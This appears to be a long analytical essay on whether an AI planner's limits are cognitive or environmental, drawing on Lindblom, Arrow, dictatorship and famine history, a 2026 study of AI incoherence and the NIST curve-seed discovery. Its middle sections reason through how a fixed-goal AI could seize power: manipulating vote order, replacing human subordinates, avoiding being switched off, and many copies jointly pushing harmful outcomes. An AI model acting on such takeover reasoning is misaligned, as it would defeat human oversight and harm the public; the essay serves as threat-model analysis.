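The unlimited-reasoning test leaves everyone else unchanged, so it describes a single superior AI among ordinary people. Such an AI could calculate how firms would respond to a tax credit and find most of the loopholes in a target before managers did. It could also exploit the habits of opponents who couldn't predict it. But the AI would still face distrust of its promises, missing data on how people react to untried policies, cut-offs that make any public forecast wrong, and opponents who lose little by acting at random.

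If rivals have similar AI, better reasoning gains the planner less. In the rating system used for chess, two equal players each have an expected score of 50%. If one improves by 200 points, that player's expected score rises to about 76%. If the other also improves by 200 points, it returns to 50%, though both now play better. Similarly, AI may help a tax office close loopholes but also help tax lawyers find new ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model doesn't include this effect. In the model, AI gives headquarters more processing power, but managers never use AI to outwit headquarters.

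In the invented figures for the price-level plan, unlimited reasoning raised the plan's value from 40 to 55, but this also assumes that nobody else improves. If rivals' AI reduced the plan's value by 10, the planner would gain only 5. Nobody has good evidence on how large this effect would be for a government.

Using AI could also make people easier to predict. Lucas's calculation assumes that firms understand a temporary tax credit and respond to it sensibly, which a small firm with no tax adviser may not do. If every firm had a good AI adviser, the response would probably be larger and closer to what Lucas calculated. So the spread of AI should make people more predictable unless they have a reason to surprise the planner, in which case it should make them less predictable.

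It also matters whether people use the same AI. When drivers make up their own minds, a small change in a traffic forecast changes only a few drivers' routes. But a million drivers following one navigation system might all switch roads at the same predicted level of traffic, which could make any public forecast wrong. The system could prevent this by sending some drivers each way. Rivals who all use one system may also make the same mistakes, which a planner with a copy of that system could anticipate.

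The number of rivals matters most when a plan depends on each of them, because the risks multiply as they do in a plan with many steps. If ten parties have AI similar in ability to the planner's, and the planner can predict each of them 90% of the time, the plan works about 35% of the time, assuming the prediction errors are independent. Under the same assumption, a lone superior AI that could predict each of them 99% of the time would succeed about 90% of the time.

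## Do conflicts over values bind an AI with one fixed goal?

An administrator who could predict how every bank and borrower would respond to a credit rule would still have to decide whose interests the rule should serve. Lindblom treated this conflict over values as one of the two basic obstacles to comprehensive planning, alongside complexity. A benevolent planner faces it because it tries to serve the differing values of the people affected, but a fixed-goal AI may not, because it pursues one goal of its own.

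### Why planners can't just ask people what they want

Citizens disagree about what policy is for, and Lindblom argued that elections don't settle the disagreement. If the winning candidate differed from the loser on both taxes and foreign policy, nobody can tell which issue decided people's votes. Most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Americans don't even agree on majority rule, since their constitution gives every state two senators regardless of population, and Congress has let farmers alone vote on some farm policies.

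A survey of everyone's priorities wouldn't solve this, because people, like Lindblom's fruit shopper, discover many of their priorities only by choosing. In another of his examples, someone buying a car may not think about looks until they have to choose between two particular cars. Lindblom thought that in the long run policies shape objectives as much as the reverse.

A planner also can't settle the ends first and then look for the means, because people often value the means for their own sake. One voter may see a tax cut as a way to reduce unemployment, while another wants the tax cut itself. The Texas Politics Project's *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* makes the same point about traffic. A city can reduce congestion by building highways or mass transit, but many people want one or the other regardless of its effect on congestion. A planner who makes less congestion the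 goal and then picks the cheapest way to achieve it has already overruled those people's preferences.

Lindblom proposed getting around the problem by seeking agreement on policies instead of objectives, since people can support a sales tax for different reasons. The economist Abram Bergson, in a comment published with Lindblom's chapter, doubted that this avoids as much of the problem as it seems to. Even a small policy changes what many households can buy, so an official comparing two small policies still needs some principle for weighing one household's gain against another's loss. Bergson was right that small steps don't remove the problem, but they do make each mistake less harmful.

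### Three groups and three policies

Suppose a government facing inflation can limit credit (A), raise taxes (B), or let prices rise (C). Three groups of equal size rank the options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers | A, limit credit | B, raise taxes | C, let prices rise |
| Families who need mortgages | B, raise taxes | C, let prices rise | A, limit credit |
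| Shopkeepers | C, let prices rise | A, limit credit | B, raise taxes |

Each group's ranking makes sense, because savers want inflation stopped, families fear losing their mortgages, and shopkeepers hate taxes. But savers and shopkeepers prefer A to B, savers and families prefer B to C, and families and shopkeepers prefer C to A. Whichever option the government chooses, two thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative.

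The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow suggested that one had arisen in Congress, where members had to choose among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and religious schools. He then proved that no alternative to majority voting can always avoid such circles while also meeting a few modest-sounding conditions.

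His theorem concerns any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
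- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the second, and many other familiar methods fail the fourth, whose purpose is the hardest to see. Suppose a rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three voters rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters now move C to the bottom of their lists, A beats B by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

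The theorem doesn't stop governments from making decisions, and circles may be fairly rare. If all rankings were equally likely and many people voted, three options would produce a circle about 9% of the time. Real opinions are more orderly. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the options lie on a single scale, such as tighter or looser credit, and people prefer options closer to their favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Circles become more likely when a policy has several dimensions, as a whole budget does. The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that "the will of the people" is an illusion, but Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples in 2003 and argued that nearly all of them were mistaken.

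### Why intelligence alone doesn't help a benevolent planner

Arrow assumed that the planner already knows everyone's preferences, so neither better data nor better reasoning would remove the circle. The limit is therefore environmental by the unlimited-reasoning test.

A planner can escape it by using more than rankings. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include how much people gain or lose from each option. Suppose savers give A, B and C scores of 10, 8 and 0, families give them 0, 10 and 3, and shopkeepers give them 5, 0 and 10. The totals are 15 for A, 18 for B and 13 for C, so B wins. But if the shopkeepers are poorer than the others and the planner counts their scores twice, the totals are 20, 18 and 23, and C wins. A very intelligent planner could measure the effects on each group far better than today's officials can, but the winner would still depend on how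 much it chose to count a loss to one group against a gain to another.

People also have reasons to misreport their preferences. In the points example, the two voters who favour B can make it win by ranking C above A, even if they prefer A to C. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that every rule that picks one winner from three or more possible options, without using chance, either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards somebody for lying.

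Intelligence does help a benevolent planner in one important way, by finding new options. Lindblom cited the management writer Mary Parker Follett, who thought negotiators can often do better than a compromise by finding an arrangement that gives each side what it most wanted. If some policy D would stop inflation without hurting borrowers or raising taxes, all three groups might rank it first. To the extent that people fight only because nobody has thought of D, their conflict results from a cognitive limit. Once the planner has found every such improvement, though, any further gain for one group comes at another's expense.

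Some philosophers would say that the planner could then work out which outcome is really best. Arrow noted that a tradition going back to Plato held that there is a social good independent of anyone's desires, which philosophical inquiry could discover. If that is true, an unlimited reasoner might find the answer, and more of the limit would be cognitive. The shopkeepers would still have to accept the answer. People have also used the idea of a discoverable social good to justify government by an elite.

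### A planner with a single will

Suppose an AI prefers A, perhaps because its developers trained it to protect the value of a pension fund and limiting credit does that best. It doesn't need to combine the three rankings. Families and shopkeepers both prefer C to A, but that gives the AI no reason to choose C.

Arrow saw this exception from the start. In an ideal dictatorship, he wrote, there is "but one will involved in choice", so the dictator's choices can be as consistent as any individual's. Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

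1. Conflict over values limits a planner because the planner has to combine many people's values into one consistent set of priorities.
2. A fixed-goal AI doesn't combine people's values, because it uses only its own goal.
3. Conflict over values therefore doesn't limit a fixed-goal AI in this way.

The conclusion follows, and Lindblom's work supports the second premise. He called the partisanship of officials "an asset (because it simplifies)", and a toll-road authority can oppose a new highway without a theory of the public good. A fixed-goal AI would resemble the toll-road authority more than the administrator who has to rank all of society's values.

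Other people's disagreements can even help such an AI. If it could choose the order of a legislature's votes, it would put B against C first. B would win, then lose to A. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies vary in two or more dimensions, someone who controls the order of votes can usually lead a majority to almost any outcome, if members vote for what they prefer at each step. Members who see the trick can defeat it. If the families vote for C in the first round, C wins and then beats A. So the AI has this advantage only if it is better at such reasoning than the legislators and their advisers.

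### Other people's values come back as resistance

Families who lose their mortgages may protest, sue, or vote the government out. An AI that ignored their values would still have to take their actions into account. Suppose A is worth 10 to the AI and C is worth 4. If opposition would reduce A's value by 3, A is still the better choice, at 7. If opposition would reduce it by 8, A is worth only 2 and C is better.

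The first premise leaves out that conflict over values also limits planners by creating opponents, which binds a fixed-goal AI too. But the AI has to count only the losses of people who can make trouble for it, while a benevolent planner also has to count the losses of people who can't. Lindblom thought democracies hold together by giving each group whatever it demands in exchange for its consent. An AI in a democracy would have to make the same concessions, unless it could find a way to make a group's consent unnecessary.

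Dictators have tried to do that, so their experience is the nearest human comparison. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less reason they have to tell him what they think, so a powerful dictator cannot know how much support he has. Suppose 30 of his 100 senior officials secretly oppose him. If he punishes critics, all 100 applaud, and he cannot tell who the 30 are. If he stops punishing them, he will hear from some of the 30, but they will also hear from each other. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore don't rely on fear alone, but also overpay the people whose support they need so that those people have something to lose.

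Fear distorts reports about crops as well as loyalty. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes when the real figure was about 200 million. A state that took a quarter of the announced harvest would have taken nearly half of the real one. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a purge of "rightists", which made honest reports even more dangerous. That year the state collected about 40% of a much smaller harvest, though it sold some of the grain back to the villages. Most estimates of the famine's death toll lie between 15 and 45 million.

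Ambition as well as fear motivated provincial leaders. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that those with the most to gain from promotion tended to take more grain from their provinces.

Mao's plan failed disastrously even though he did not have to add up the villagers' preferences. This is good evidence that a single will at the top doesn't make up for a shortage of facts. Better reasoning would have made up for part of that shortage. The announced harvest was almost twice the previous year's, and a competent analyst should have disbelieved it, as some officials did. But even an unlimited reasoner could not have worked out from the false reports which villages had grain to spare.

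The famine is much weaker evidence about holding power. By any benevolent standard, Mao's planning was among the worst in history. He handed the daily running of the government to colleagues for a few years, but he remained party chairman until he died in 1976.

Other dictators were less secure, and the main danger came from the people who worked for them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds.

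An AI might avoid both of these problems if it could replace its human subordinates. Copies of the AI would have no careers to protect, and if they shared its goal they would have no reason to deceive or overthrow it. The AI could measure a harvest with cameras and meters instead of asking a village official. To that extent, dictatorships make an AI's prospects look worse than they are.

In other respects they make its prospects look better. An AI starts without the army, police force and tax office that a dictator takes over. Until it could run power stations and chip factories without human help, it would depend on people who could lie to it or switch it off. The villagers would still know things about their land that no camera records. Lindblom's warning that every subdivision develops its own goals could also apply to copies of the AI that learn from different work, so their loyalty shouldn't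 be assumed without evidence.

### Is one goal ever enough?

A goal that sounds simple may not settle what to do in a new situation. Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep prices level. When phones replace cameras, maps and alarm clocks, it has to decide how much cheaper photography has become. One reasonable method might show that prices rose 2% over the year, and another that they fell 1%. Like Lindblom's car buyer, the AI would then find out what it wants by facing the choice.

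This is less of a problem for the AI than for a government. A statistical office has to defend its method to unions, pensioners and bondholders, who gain or lose by it, whereas the AI can pick either method and carry on. Many of its next steps would be the same either way, since influence over the central bank would help it control either index. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued more generally that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. An AI could therefore be unsure what it ultimately wants and still have good reason to seek power. A vague goal would be a bigger problem if copies of the AI interpreted it differently, because they could work against each other.

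An AI with several goals could also avoid the problem a divided society faces, because a single system can put its drives on one scale and add them up without having to convince anyone that the weights are fair. If three drives instead each ranked the options and the majority won, the votes could cycle as they do among the savers, families and shopkeepers.

### Do real AI systems have coherent goals?

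The second premise also assumes that an AI acts consistently on whatever goal it has. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related question in a project from an Anthropic fellowship programme. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

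error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The team called the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". If the right answer is 10, a model that always says 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average is correct, so all of its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

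The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, variance's share of error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steadily reduces a mathematical quantity. Bigger versions learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

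Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an AI with one fixed goal would be a poor model of real systems, which would gain less from escaping the conflict over values.

Critics replied that the measure doesn't show this. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as almost perfectly incoherent, even though it rarely misses its target by much. The measure would also count a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. RobertM thought the results on model size leaned against the claim that larger models are less coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains the finding about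 long reasoning differently. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can justify several. The extra variation in answers would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post had overstated the implications. But the researcher defended the paper, arguing that an AI that consistently schemed against its developers would show up as bias, and that errors that vary from run to run are less dangerous because they don't all serve the same unwanted goal.

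This defence is weaker for an AI that runs in many copies, because the copies can have a strong common direction even if each one seems incoherent. Suppose each copy pushes events one unit in some harmful direction or one unit the opposite way, and the right amount of pushing is zero. If each way is equally likely, the pushes of a thousand copies mostly cancel, typically leaving about 32 units. If each copy instead pushes the harmful way 55% of the time, its average push is 0.1, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.99. By the paper's measure, its errors are 99% incoherent. Yet a thousand copies together push about 100 units the harmful way, give or take 32, and a million copies push about 100,000, give or take 1,000. This assumes that the copies act independently and that their pushes add up, which would be false of a secret plan that one careless copy could expose.

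An AI also doesn't need to be perfectly coherent to gain an advantage. Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that a more intelligent but less coherent agent could permanently disempower a less intelligent one. Some people gain power even though they change their minds and break their resolutions.

The experiments are most useful as evidence about long plans. If scatter grows with the number of steps, an AI will find a months-long scheme harder to carry out than an hour-long one. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces the scatter, but noted that this may be impractical when an action can't be undone. The models they tested are now old, and they acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. The results therefore give some reason to doubt that AI systems of 2025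 had a single fixed goal, but very little reason to think that later ones couldn't have one.

### From governing to seizing power

People often cite bad government planning as evidence that an AI would plan badly too, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the governments failed. Suppose 20 public programmes failed, 10 because their supporters wanted incompatible things and 10 because nobody foresaw how people would respond. An AI whose goal was to govern well could learn from all 20. If its only goal were power, it could discount most of the first 10 but would still have to take the other 10 seriously.

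Real cases are harder to sort, because the same disagreement can both confuse a programme's aims and create opponents to it. Bendor found strong support for the effect of conflicting preferences, but much of that effect works through votes and vetoes, which would still obstruct an AI. Some cases are clear, though. An AI that cared only about farm surpluses could easily have put a value on Washington's subsidised school lunches. The late deliveries at the L'vov television plant would have delayed an AI as much as anyone else.

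The difficulty of governing well is therefore weaker evidence that seizing power is difficult. Conflicts over values are hardest on the planner people would most like to have, one that takes all their interests seriously. But seizing power has its own difficulty, because savers, families and shopkeepers who can't agree about inflation might still share the goal of preventing an AI takeover.

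## Why is the line between the two kinds of limit blurry?

Conflicts over values constrain a benevolent planner more than an AI with one goal, so what counts as a limit depends partly on who is planning. Whether a limit is cognitive or environmental can also depend on the planner and on what the planner is free to do about it.

Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the task environment, the other is the actor's ability to compute, and it takes both to cut. On this view, no one can explain a decision by studying only the mind or only the situation. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon described people's usual inability to find the best solution to a real problem as a fact about "the relation between" a very complex world and their modest abilities. *The Dynamics of Situation Awareness*, a chapter on interface design, likewise treats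 people's awareness of a situation as a joint product of their work and their limits.

In Simon's best-known example, an ant's winding path across a beach reflects the shape of the beach more than anything in the ant. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, explains that the actor's inner workings still matter because they stay the same from one environment to the next. This suggests that we can tell the blades apart by changing one and leaving the other alone. The unlimited-reasoning test does this by making reasoning perfect, but it gives a clear answer only if we know exactly what belongs to the other blade.

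### The seeds that looked lost

A record can look random to one reader and not to another. Suppose a program starts a well-known random-number generator from the clock, in whole seconds, and uses it to toss a simulated coin. A year has about 32 million seconds, so someone who knows the year and the generator has that many starting values to try. After 25 tosses, about one wrong value would still match by chance. After 50, the chance that any wrong value matches is about 3 in 100 million. Someone who has found the right value can predict every later toss, while anyone who hasn't tried the values can only guess.

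In October 2026 an AI solved a real puzzle of this kind. Many of the digital signatures that secure the web rely on equations, called elliptic curves, that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve came from a number called a seed. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to hide a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes the best explanation available until then, in which an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

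Solinas didn't remember the sentence, and he died in 2023. NIST had no record of it either, judging by a 2019 reply quoted in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The sentence seemed lost, which would have made the limit environmental.

An Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Claude solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from a standard random-number generator that somebody had started from the clock in 1997 and 1998. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the procedure and getting the same seeds. The generator produced one byte at a time, and the program tried each run of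 20 bytes as a seed, rejecting any that gave an unsuitable curve. The seed for P-256, a widely used curve, was the 1,842nd candidate after a start at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

So the limit had been cognitive all along. The published seeds and common knowledge about 1990s computers provided all the information needed to find the answer. Computing power was sufficient too, since trying 2,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 takes about 2.5 trillion steps of the generator, or 42 minutes at a billion steps a second. People lacked the right hypothesis, and Valsorda's 2023 bounty for the answer had pointed them towards sentences.

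The discovery also made a hidden weakness much less plausible. The NSA could have picked from only about a billion seeds by choosing the starting second, and the one technique experts had proposed for exploiting such a choice needed about a trillion times as many.

Most missing facts are harder to recover. A wrong theory would produce a particular 20-byte seed by luck only about once in 2¹⁶⁰ tries, so a match confirms the theory. Records about shops or voters rarely confirm a theory so completely. Even for the seeds, the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable ones as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones the NSA left out. If the NSA had rolled dice instead, there would have been no starting time to find. Someone who sees the first ten of twenty fair dice rolls learns nothing about the other ten, however well they reason.

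### Information depends on the reader

Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, ignores how hard a message is to read. An encrypted message can contain as much information about an enemy's plans as the original, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. If *V* is the set of prediction methods a reader can use, the usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is

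I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The first term on the right is the lowest average surprise the reader can achieve without seeing *X*, and the second is the lowest after seeing it. Surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the reader gave to what happened.

Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack on Monday or Tuesday. Without a message, the average surprise is 1 bit. An intercepted message that names the day gives 1 bit of usable information to someone who can decode it and none to someone who can make nothing of it. A third reader can't decode the message but has noticed that long messages usually mean Monday and short ones Tuesday. If guessing from length is right 90% of the time, this reader's average surprise is 0.47 bits, so the message provides 0.53 bits of usable information. If a colleague decodes the message and passes on the text, all three readers get the full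 bit, so computation has created usable information without adding any new facts.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies this measure, adds that the value can be negative for a single case. If a long message happens to mean Tuesday, the reader who gave Tuesday a 10% chance has 3.3 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for someone who never saw the message.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also separate what a reader can learn from data from what will look random to that reader. They consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

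length of the program + average surprise that remains when using it.

The length of the chosen program is the "epiplexity", which measures how much structure the reader can extract. The remaining surprise measures how random the data look to that reader. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 scores low on both, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Fair coin tosses have almost no structure and a lot of surprise. The output of a strong random-number generator looks like coin tosses to a reader with limited time, but a reader with unlimited time could work out the starting value. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

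Finzi and colleagues tested the idea by training language models on rows of 64 cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell to 0 or 1 based on the previous states of that cell and its two neighbours, and the models had to predict the row after 48 steps. They soon mastered one rule, which had little structure to learn. They made no progress on another, and on a third they kept improving with more computing power. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have predicted all three perfectly. In a related test, the researchers hid some of the starting cells, and the computation needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number hidden. One would expect this if the model had to try every combination, as with the starting seconds.

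A reasoner with less computing power may also need more concepts. In the Game of Life, where cells on a grid follow a few simple rules, an unlimited reasoner can simulate every cell. A limited one does better by learning about "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. Economic planning may be similar. An official who can't follow every household relies on concepts like recession and collects statistics to measure them. A planner that could follow every household would want different data, so a planner's reasoning ability partly determines which data it is missing.

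### Buying data with better questions

The unlimited-reasoning test holds the planner's data fixed, so it treats the lack of any fact that nobody has collected as an environmental limit. But a good reasoner can often find a less expensive way to collect the same facts.

Suppose a food agency knows that exactly one of 1,000 batches of grain is poisoned. Testing the batches one at a time could take 999 tests. The agency could instead number the batches in binary, using ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit, containing a sample from every batch with a 1 in that place. Testing the ten mixtures would then reveal the number of the poisoned batch, provided that mixing doesn't dilute the poison too much to detect.

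Better reasoning can also reduce the data a policy trial needs. Say an administrator needs 400 randomly chosen towns to measure the effect of a credit rule on loan defaults, but can afford only 40. If the administrator can pair towns so well that their default rates have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the comparison falls to a tenth, and 40 towns are enough. If the administrator misses these pairs, the resulting ignorance is environmental when we hold the data fixed, but cognitive when we hold only the budget fixed, because a better reasoner would have found them.

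Good design can't shorten every wait. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, makes this point about medicine. Only about 600 of some 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment. Much of the gap comes from unfinished science, which better reasoning could speed up, but researchers often have to observe a drug's effect on the whole body, and a trial can't run faster than the body responds. Experimenters also need access. The agency can't sample grain in a locked warehouse, and a government might not let an AI try out credit rules on towns.

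A planner also has to decide which facts are worth gathering. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of gaining the country 100 million dollars and a 40% chance of losing it 100 million. Adopting the rule untested is worth 20 million on average. If a trial could show in advance whether the rule would gain or lose money, the government would adopt it only if it would gain, which is worth 60 million on average. The trial is therefore worth up to 40 million. But if waiting for the results uses up half of the rule's benefit, the 60 million falls to 30 million, and the trial is worth only 10 million. Better reasoning helps the planner make this calculation but doesn't give the planner more time.

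### Choosing an easier problem

Simon listed four ways people deal with uncertainty, and only one is to improve data and forecasts. People also keep inventory or buy insurance to soften the effect of errors, make themselves less dependent on what competitors do, and look for more options when the known ones are risky. Similarly, one commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay about chaos suggests asking a superintelligent adviser for plans instead of predictions, since the plans could avoid relying on predicting the unpredictable.

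Simon and his colleagues did something like this for factories, which have to set production before they know what they will sell. Suppose a factory makes *x* units, its sales have an average of *m* and a variance of *v*, and the cost of making too many or too few grows with the square of the gap. Then

average cost = (x − m)² + v.

Since *v* doesn't depend on *x*, the best choice is to make *m* units, however unpredictable sales are. The manager needs to know only the average. Real costs don't follow this formula exactly, but Simon thought it was often close enough to give good decisions. By choosing this approximation, his team reduced both the computation and the data a manager needed.

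The unpredictability still costs money. If *v* is 400, even the best choice has an average cost of 400, and a forecasting method that halved the variance would save 200. The television plant at L'vov couldn't find out to within three or four months when parts would arrive. If it had kept four months' supply, the delivery dates would have mattered much less, but storing the parts would have been expensive, and shortages would have got worse if every plant had done the same.

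Some goals depend on the unpredictable part, such as making money by betting on the exact date of a financial crash. It is also hard to know in advance whether a way round exists, so an obstacle that looks environmental may be one that nobody has found a way round yet. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that no general procedure can tell whether a process has a shortcut, so people often find out only by looking for one and failing. In 2024, DeepMind tested how far a chess program could get by judging positions without searching ahead. It reached a rating of nearly 2900 in fast online games but was weaker than the searching program it had learned from. This suggests that judgement can't fully replace search in chess, but doesn't prove it.

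### When the environment can think

A planner's environment includes other people who are also reasoning, so the planner's best choice can depend on theirs. Simon called this difficulty the "permanent and ineradicable scandal" of economic theory, and traced it to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who studied markets with only a few producers. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If one firm expects the other to make 40 units, it does best to make 40 as well, and earns 1,600. If it expects the other to make 60, it does best to make 30, and earns 900. So neither firm has a best output until it knows what the other will do.

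One actor's environmental limit can depend on another's reasoning. Suppose a smuggler chooses between two roads using a pseudorandom number generator seeded with the time. An investigator with unlimited reasoning could work out the seed from past trips and predict the next road. If the smuggler rolls dice instead, even that investigator couldn't predict it. The investigator's limit is therefore cognitive if the smuggler uses the generator, but environmental if the smuggler knows enough to use dice.

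Opponents can also make up for weaker reasoning by reacting quickly. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that less intelligent agents can undo a cleverer agent's interventions if they check and correct their situation more often.

Whether a limit is cognitive or environmental can also depend on whom we are considering. Suppose 55% of voters oppose a tax, including 15% who misunderstand it. Their opposition is part of the finance minister's environment, but the misunderstanding is a cognitive limit for the country as a whole. The limit may be partly cognitive for the minister too, because a minister who reasoned better might find an explanation that convinces the 15%. The unlimited-reasoning test allows for this, since it keeps the voters' abilities fixed but not their opinions.

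### Does the distinction survive?

These examples may show only that people often leave out details they need to state. Let *s* be a full description of the planner's situation, including its data, its deadline, what it may measure or change, and how its opponents behave. Let *W* be the value of the best plan that a given reasoner could make and carry out in that situation. Then

cognitive shortfall = W(unlimited reasoning, s) − W(actual reasoning, s),

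and the rest of the shortfall from a perfect plan is environmental. Once we specify *s*, both amounts are definite, even if nobody can measure them.

This is compatible with Simon's scissors, because we can ask what sharpening one blade would do without dividing the cut between the two. Similarly, widening a field 5 metres long by 1 metre adds 5 square metres, even though nobody can say how much of the field's area comes from its width and how much from its length. Simon (1986), in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, insisted on distinguishing the real world from the actor's perception of it and reasoning about it.

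The information measures also support the distinction. Xu and colleagues show that their measure equals Shannon's when the reader can use every possible method. They also show that data with no statistical connection to a question give no reader any usable information about it. So some limits, like the unseen dice, are environmental for any reasoner who has only those data.

So the distinction holds only for a specified situation. The table classifies one obstacle, an administrator's ignorance of how shops would respond to a new credit rule, in five situations.

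| Situation | What unlimited reasoning would add | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is due today, and no records bear on the question | Nothing | Environmental |
| The decision is due today, and the files hold sales and loan records from similar rules | A good estimate from records that people couldn't analyse | Mainly cognitive |
| The administrator has two years and permission to run a trial | A cheaper and clearer trial, but no shorter wait | Mixed |
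| The administrator may choose a different policy, and one exists that works however shops respond | The other policy | Cognitive |
| Shops have skilled advisers looking for ways round the rule | A rule with fewer loopholes, but not a full forecast of what the advisers will try | Mixed |

Two categories are also rather coarse. *The Structure of Opacity* uses five, based on whether the planner lacks intelligence, resources, data, agreed preferences, or a shortcut that avoids simulating every step. The last kind of limit can be cognitive or environmental. It is cognitive if the planner knows the rules and the exact starting point, because an unlimited reasoner could then run the whole simulation. If the system is chaotic and nobody can measure the starting point precisely enough, the limit is environmental.

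It is often hard to tell which row of the table applies, because nobody has an unlimited reasoner to run the test with. Before October 2026, most people would have put the elliptic-curve seeds in the first row (no useful records), but they belonged in the second. A planner can show that a limit is cognitive by overcoming it through reasoning alone, but failing to do so doesn't show that it is environmental.

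People make the opposite mistake as well. Simon described experiments in which subjects had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% one symbol and 30% another. Someone who always guesses the common symbol is right 70% of the time, and no reasoning can improve on that. Almost all the subjects looked for a pattern instead and guessed each symbol about as often as it appeared, so they were right only about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

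## Does an AI need comprehensive planning to gain power?

Nobody can predict Simon's random sequences better than by guessing the more common symbol every time. Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that long-range strategy is often similar. They thought that beyond some horizon, simple rules of thumb work about as well as any amount of reasoning, so an AI that planned years ahead would have little advantage over people. Their critics accept some of this but doubt that an AI would need long-range plans to gain power.

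### From chaos to the chief executive

Barak and Edelman grant that AI may one day far outperform people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI that can carry out plans lasting years. They doubt only that its plans would be much better than those of people with their own AI tools.

They first argue that forecast errors grow with the time horizon until they are as large as those of a simple rule, such as predicting the season's average weather. As a hypothetical example, the simple rule might have an error of 10 at every horizon, while the best possible forecast has an error of 1 a week ahead, 6 a year ahead and 9.9 ten years ahead. Reasoning could then reduce the error by at most 9 points a week ahead, 4 a year ahead and 0.1 ten years ahead.

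Barak and Edelman infer that better reasoning helps engineers more than leaders. Inspectors can judge a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy until much of the ten years has passed. Barak and Edelman use "short-term AI" for systems that produce work people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a program or a choice of shares for the coming week, and "long-term AI" for systems that pursue goals over years.

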